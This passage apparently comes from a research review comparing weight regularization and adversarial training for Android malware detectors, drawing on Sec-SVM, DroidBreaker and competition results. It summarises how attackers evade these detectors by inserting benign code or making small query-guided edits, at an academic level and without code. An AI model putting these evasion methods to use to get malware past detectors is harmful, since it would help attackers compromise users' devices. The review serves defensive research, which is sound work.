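Among malware studies, the work of Yang and colleagues (2017) on Android apps comes closest to combining weight regularization with adversarial training. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, it responds to an attack that alters apps with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful variants and alters them again. The defense uses adversarial training on half of the attacker's altered apps, a separate detector for altered apps, and the bounded weights of Sec-SVM. But the survey lists the first two as separate defenses and discusses the bounded weights elsewhere, so it doesn't establish that Yang and colleagues ever trained one detector with both adversarial training and bounded weights. It also doesn't give the results needed to calculate what either contributed.

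A study on images combines them explicitly. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, minimise

L_clean + λ₁·L_adv + λ₂·‖W‖₂²,

where L_clean is the loss on the original images, L_adv is the loss on altered ones, and ‖W‖₂² is the sum of squared weights. They set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.005, and tested six network designs. They report that the method greatly improves robustness, but their own figures don't support this. The table shows the accuracy of one of the designs, ResNet50, on small color photographs in ten classes:

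| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one large step | 61.25% | 18.44% |
| PGD, many small steps from a random start | 43.75% | 87.50% |
| BIM, many small steps | 47.82% | 0.00% |
| C&W, smallest change that fools the network | 84.11% | 0.00% |

The defended network did worse under three of the four attacks. PGD and BIM are nearly the same attack, so it is implausible that accuracy was 87.5 percent under PGD and zero under BIM. One large step also reduced accuracy far more than PGD's many small steps, which is a standard warning sign of masking or a faulty attack. A later table in the same paper lists the defense's accuracy under C&W as 91.50 percent instead of zero.

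Even if its figures were reliable, the study couldn't isolate the penalty's effect, because it has no network trained with the penalty alone. It lists a baseline with standard adversarial training but doesn't describe the training settings, and the baseline's 30 percent accuracy under PGD is lower than the undefended network's. The result for AlexNet, an older and shallower design, is more informative. AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 12.5 percent, little better than guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest that the penalty constrained the network too much, which would fit the concern about combining two restraints. When they penalised the input gradient instead of the weights, five of the six designs fell to 9.4 percent.

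*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* provides better evidence that the penalty matters, because it found that the amount of weight decay affected robustness even under adversarial training. A researcher who compares two versions of adversarial training with different weight decay settings may therefore mistake an effect of weight decay for an effect of the training method.

Image results can show that weight decay is worth tuning during adversarial training, but not whether or how much it would help a malware detector. The image attacks change thousands of pixels slightly. Adversarial regularization succeeded on Android apps when attacks made many small changes like these, and failed when they completely flipped a few features. Image benchmarks also tend to have classes of equal size and no limit on false alarms, so they don't measure how much a weight penalty reduces detection at a threshold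 that a vendor could use.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

The survey's definitions of the two methods fit into a single objective:

L(D) + β·L(D′) + λ·Ω(θ),

where D contains the original training programs, D′ the altered ones, and Ω(θ) is the weight penalty. Setting β and λ to zero or to a positive value gives four networks:

| | No weight penalty (λ = 0) | Weight penalty (λ > 0) |
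|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training (β = 0) | Ordinary network | Penalty alone |
| Adversarial training (β > 0) | Adversarial training alone | Both |

The difference between the two networks in the bottom row shows what the penalty adds to adversarial training, and the difference between the two in the top row shows what it does alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 added features evade the ordinary network in 90 percent of cases, the network with only the penalty in 70 percent, the network with only adversarial training in 40 percent, and the network with both in 35 percent. The penalty then lowers the evasion rate by 20 points alone but by only 5 points on top of adversarial training, so most of its benefit overlaps with what adversarial training already provides. Comparing only the ordinary network with the network that has both would show a 55-point reduction but not this overlap.

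The researchers would have to choose the penalty's strength separately for each row, because adversarial training already restrains the weights and may need a weaker penalty. They would also have to set each network's threshold to the same false positive rate and use the same dropout throughout. If they train with Adam, they should use the AdamW variant. Repeating the experiment with different training samples, as Demontis and colleagues did ten times, would show whether a difference of a few points is more than chance. Extra columns could test bounded or non-negative weights in place of weight decay.

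The choice of attacks matters most. The attacker should know each network's weights and prepare new changes for each network, flipping features both one at a time and in large groups. At least one type of attack should be absent from training. If the penalty helps only against that attack, it is probably protecting features that the training attack missed. If it also helps on new malware altered by the training attack, it is more likely preventing memorisation, and the researchers should check whether shorter training has the same effect.

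## Do the gains hold when attackers adapt and change real programs?

The gains mostly don't hold when attackers adapt and change real programs. Among regularized detectors, Sec-SVM, the linear detector with bounded weights, has the most evidence from such attacks. Attackers who knew its weights evaded it in every test that ran to completion. Its more evenly spread weights still forced them to change more features, but the extra changes added little difficulty. There is much less evidence for neural networks with weight decay.

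### What a feature vector leaves out

Because some feature vectors correspond to no working app, an attack on feature vectors can overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because such attacks usually have a budget of flipped features, and one edit to a program can flip many at once. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the unplanned changes side-effect features. If x is the app's feature vector and δ is the change the attacker wants, the modified app has the features

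x + δ + η,

where η contains the side effects. For example, a function copied from a benign app brings along the other code it needs. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may lower the malware score or raise it.

The earlier example detectors, A and B, show both possibilities. Each gives a malicious app a score of 2.8, but an attacker needs to add only one feature to evade A and four to evade B, whose weights are even. If a single piece of benign code contains all five features useful to the attacker, adding it lowers both scores to −1, so B's even weights offer no extra protection. If the same code also contains three suspicious features with a weight of 0.4 each, both scores end at 0.2 and the attack fails.

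Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real program can succeed only if some permitted change to its feature vector succeeds. They also prove the converse for attackers who can produce every permitted change in a working program. A guarantee for feature vectors therefore carries over to real programs, but only if the permitted changes include everything a real edit can do to the features. For example, a proof that no 20 feature flips can evade a detector does not cover an edit that flips 50.

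The attacker may also design the attack with knowledge of the defense, which is called an adaptive attack. Against a detector with regularized weights, this mainly means using the detector's own weights to choose what to change. Demontis and colleagues already did this in their perfect-knowledge tests of Sec-SVM, but they edited only feature vectors, not actual programs.

### Sec-SVM against modified apps

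Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN's ordinary support vector machine and Sec-SVM with full knowledge of both. They used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, split randomly into training and test sets. They limited each Sec-SVM weight to 0.25 to keep the loss in AUC to at most 2 percent.

The loss was larger at the thresholds the researchers used. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 (90 percent) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69 percent). Both detectors flagged apps that scored above zero, and the researchers didn't match their false positive rates, so the thresholds may account for part of this gap.

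The attack added code from benign apps to each detected malicious app without letting that code run. One version stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign, and a more cautious version continued until the score was typical of a benign app. Both versions evaded both detectors 100 percent of the time, excluding apps on which the program-analysis software failed. Herzog and colleagues later found the same rate for a detector of this type when they simulated such additions.

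Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, over 50 on average, but Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting features overestimates its robustness. Apps modified to evade Sec-SVM had similar overall statistics to apps modified to evade the ordinary detector, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000, so the additional changes would make little difference to an attacker with automated software.

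### The attack repeated

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, repeated this attack and compared it with their own, which makes small, separate edits instead of copying whole blocks of code. They attacked 100 detected malicious apps, again with full knowledge of the weights. Both detectors used 10,000 features. The table gives the average number of features changed:

| Attack | DREBIN | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
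|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal edits to the feature vector | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker, on real apps | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Copied code, counting only the features the attack planned for | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Copied code, counting all side effects | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

An attacker who makes precise edits needs about six times as many changes when the weights are bounded, close to the factor of 7.5 in the first tests of Sec-SVM. An attacker who copies whole blocks of code needs only 1.3 times as many, because the blocks bring in many features anyway. The bounds did not prevent evasion in either case. DroidBreaker's edits enlarged the apps by only 0.17 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for copied code.

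Without an attack, Sec-SVM again detected less malware than DREBIN, 78.7 percent compared with 87.7 percent. Both had a precision of about 73 percent. Scano and colleagues don't report false positive rates, and they didn't test an adversarially trained detector.

Their repetition also shows that apps can get past the detector and still not work as malware. The original software built only 4 of 100 apps for the attack on DREBIN and none for the attack on Sec-SVM. After a first repair, it built all of them, but none of the 50 that the researchers ran on a phone worked. After a second repair, all 50 ran without crashing. According to the table of results, 32 of them behaved as before, although the text gives 38. With DroidBreaker, 46 of 50 behaved as before.

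Pierazzi and colleagues had installed and started their own apps on an emulator, and Scano and colleagues found that the attack depended heavily on the versions of its tools. The failures may therefore partly reflect a different setup. They came from the attack software, so they don't count as successes for bounded weights.

### A competition with a limit on false alarms

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, organized a competition for robust Android malware detectors at an IEEE conference in 2025. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test apps, 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious, were from 2020 to 2022. On the two tracks with attacks, the rules allowed a detector to flag at most 1 percent of the benign apps. That limit is 100 times the false positive rate that Stokes and colleagues aimed for.

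On the feature-space track, the attacker knew which features the detector used and could query its scores without limit, but didn't have its weights. The attacker could change at most 25, 50 or 100 features. On the real-app track, the attacker modified the apps themselves, changing at most 100 features, and knew neither the model nor its features.

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the winner of the feature-space track and report the results of the other entries. The table shows the percentage of malicious apps detected:

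| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary network | 0.38 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Weak adversarial training | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | – |
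| Strong adversarial training | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | – |
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |

SVM-CB, from Angioni and colleagues, bounds only the weights of unstable features. C-PCT is a neural network updated on new apps over time, with training meant to preserve its earlier correct classifications. The next three rows are networks that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained but did not enter. DeepTrust combines the two adversarially trained ones. It accepts the strong network's output if that network classifies an app as malicious with high confidence, and otherwise consults the weak one.

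Bounding the weights of a linear detector, as Sec-SVM does, helped. With 25 changed features, Sec-SVM detected 15 percent of the malware, while DREBIN detected almost none. Assuming that the malware Sec-SVM missed before the attack stayed undetected, 80 percent of the malware it had initially detected evaded it with 25 changes, and 93 percent did with 100. Sec-SVM ranked second among the official entries.

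However, an ordinary neural network without weight bounds or adversarial training did about as well as Sec-SVM, at nearly the same false positive rate. So did the network with weak adversarial training. These figures may overstate the networks' robustness, because a search can miss the best combination of changes. An attacker who sees a linear detector's scores can work out a feature's weight by flipping that feature, so the result for Sec-SVM should be close to the worst case.

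A model trained with strong adversarial training detected about three times as much altered malware as Sec-SVM at the smallest budget, but it also flagged almost four times as many benign apps, which exceeded the competition's limit. DeepTrust stayed within the limit and caught 43.3 percent of altered malware at that budget, but with 100 changes it missed four out of five malicious apps.

The networks inside DeepTrust also use weight decay, with a strength of 0.00246. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose this strength by searching for the best F1 score on unaltered apps, and they report no version without weight decay. The closest comparison to the weak network is another network with the same adversarial training settings. They mention no weight decay for this other network, which detected 31.4 percent of malware after 25 changes, while the weak network detected 17.0 percent. But the other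 network also had a higher false positive rate, 1.06 percent instead of 0.44 percent, and different layer sizes. The competition therefore doesn't show whether weight decay increased or reduced DeepTrust's robustness.

These results test SVM-CB against evasion attacks, which its original experiment did not include. Limiting about 100 weights gave far less protection than limiting all of them. A third track measured detection over time without an attack. SVM-CB is meant to slow the decline in detection, but it scored slightly lower than DREBIN on this track (0.760 compared with 0.793 on a summary of F1 scores).

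### Real apps and partial knowledge

The ranking changed on the real-app track. C-PCT detected three times as much malware as Sec-SVM, although it had been far weaker on feature vectors. DeepTrust, which ran outside the official competition on this track, detected 77.7 percent of the malware, only eight fewer apps than without an attack.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker who knows nothing about a detector can't adapt to it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's robustness partly to its unpredictability, since the attacker can't tell which network produced the score. An attacker with the weights could tell, and could search for evasive apps directly, but neither track provided the weights. As with gradient masking, many evasive apps may still exist even if the defense makes them harder to find.

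Scano and colleagues also tested attackers who lack the weights but can submit modified apps and read the scores. These attackers had 40 queries per app, and DroidBreaker could combine up to 300 edits. AdvDroidZero is an earlier attack that copies larger blocks of code. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious apps that evaded each detector:

| Attack and test data | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
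| DroidBreaker, apps from 2018 | 94 | 96 |
| DroidBreaker, competition data | 96 | 95 |
| AdvDroidZero, apps from 2018 | 84 | 89 |
| AdvDroidZero, competition data | 31 | 33 |

Sec-SVM was about as easy to evade as DREBIN in all four tests, with gaps of one to five apps out of 100. For DroidBreaker, the limit of 300 edits explains this, since needing six changes instead of one makes little difference to an attacker allowed that many. AdvDroidZero mostly failed on the competition data, about equally often against both detectors. The evasion rates include apps that evaded detection but stopped working. In a sample of 50, 92 percent of DroidBreaker's apps and 56 percent of AdvDroidZero's behaved as before.

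On the competition data, the two detectors caught exactly the same share of unaltered malware as the competition's DREBIN and Sec-SVM, so they are probably the same models, with false positive rates of about 0.4 percent.

### Adversarially trained detectors under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack can defeat adversarially trained detectors too. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked eight Android detectors in feature space only, with full knowledge of their weights. Their results show how well the best-known alternatives to weight regularization hold up, but can't be used to rank it against adversarial training, because they don't name Sec-SVM or any other weight-regularized model among the eight.

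Some of the eight combine the malware classifier with a second model that looks for altered apps. An oblivious attack ignores the second model, while an adaptive one tries to get past both. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe the adaptive attacker as minimising

L(x′) + λ · ψ(x′),

where L is small when the classifier finds the altered app x′ benign, ψ is the second model's suspicion, and λ balances the two. Their own attack, σ-binary, uses a version of this objective that also keeps the number of changed features low. The four detectors with a second model named KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN were nearly as easy to evade as an undefended network. More than 90 percent of attacks on them succeeded with fewer than 10 changed features, and all succeeded with 20.

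Adversarial training raised the number of changes needed to evade detection. Against PAD-SMA, a hybrid defense and the most robust of the eight, 36.3 percent of attacks succeeded with fewer than 10 changes, 89.8 percent with 50, and 94.6 percent with no limit. Without a limit, the attack succeeded 99.5 percent of the time against AT-rFGSM and 96.6 percent against AT-MaxMA, two other adversarially trained networks. PAD-SMA was only slightly more robust than AT-MaxMA against large changes. It was also less accurate on benign apps, so the ranking doesn't compare the defenses at equal false positive rates.

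DroidBreaker needed 6.2 changes on average to evade Sec-SVM, which bounds its weights, while most attacks on PAD-SMA, which uses adversarial training, failed with fewer than 10 changes. This comparison only suggests that strong adversarial training raises the number of changes needed more than bounded weights do, because the studies used different apps, features and permitted changes.

The results for PAD-SMA also show how much the choice of attack matters. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on changes succeeded in less than 16.6 percent of cases. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reached 79.9 percent with a version of PGD, the many-step gradient attack, and 94.6 percent with their new attack. They attribute the lower earlier figures to attacks that used too few steps and were not tuned to each defense. Stronger attacks could also succeed more often against DeepTrust,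 or against any regularized neural network that researchers have tested only with simple attacks.

### When extra changes cost an attacker something

Bounded weights force an attacker to make more changes to evade the classifier, but they don't make evasion impossible. Researchers often choose the limit on changes in an experiment. Grosse and colleagues stopped at 20 features, but an attacker can continue if the app still works and attracts no attention.

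Non-negative weights, by contrast, make evasion by additions alone impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get around this by starting from a benign app and adding only the essential malicious code. The proof doesn't cover that case, because the new app may lack suspicious features of the original malware. They leave the question to future work.

Needing more changes makes evasion harder when each change risks breaking the program. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier attack tool, by Yang and colleagues, failed after a little more than 10 modifications on average. They infer that it probably couldn't have evaded Sec-SVM, which took more than 50 changed features to evade in their own experiment. Evenly distributed weights might therefore have prevented evasion by that tool altogether. The protection disappears once someone builds a more reliable tool. Pierazzi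 and colleagues expect attackers to offer such tools as a service, so buyers wouldn't need the skill to build their own.

A second check on the app can also make extra changes harder for the attacker. A vendor could look for unusual file sizes or permissions, or remove unused permissions and unreachable code before computing the features. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such cleaning would undo simple additions to the manifest, such as those of Grosse and colleagues, and they designed their own attack to survive it. Scano and colleagues, however, write that finding unreachable code is error-prone and that they know of no machine-learning malware detector that does it. Without a check of this kind, the five additional changes that DroidBreaker needed against Sec-SVM add almost no difficulty for the attacker.
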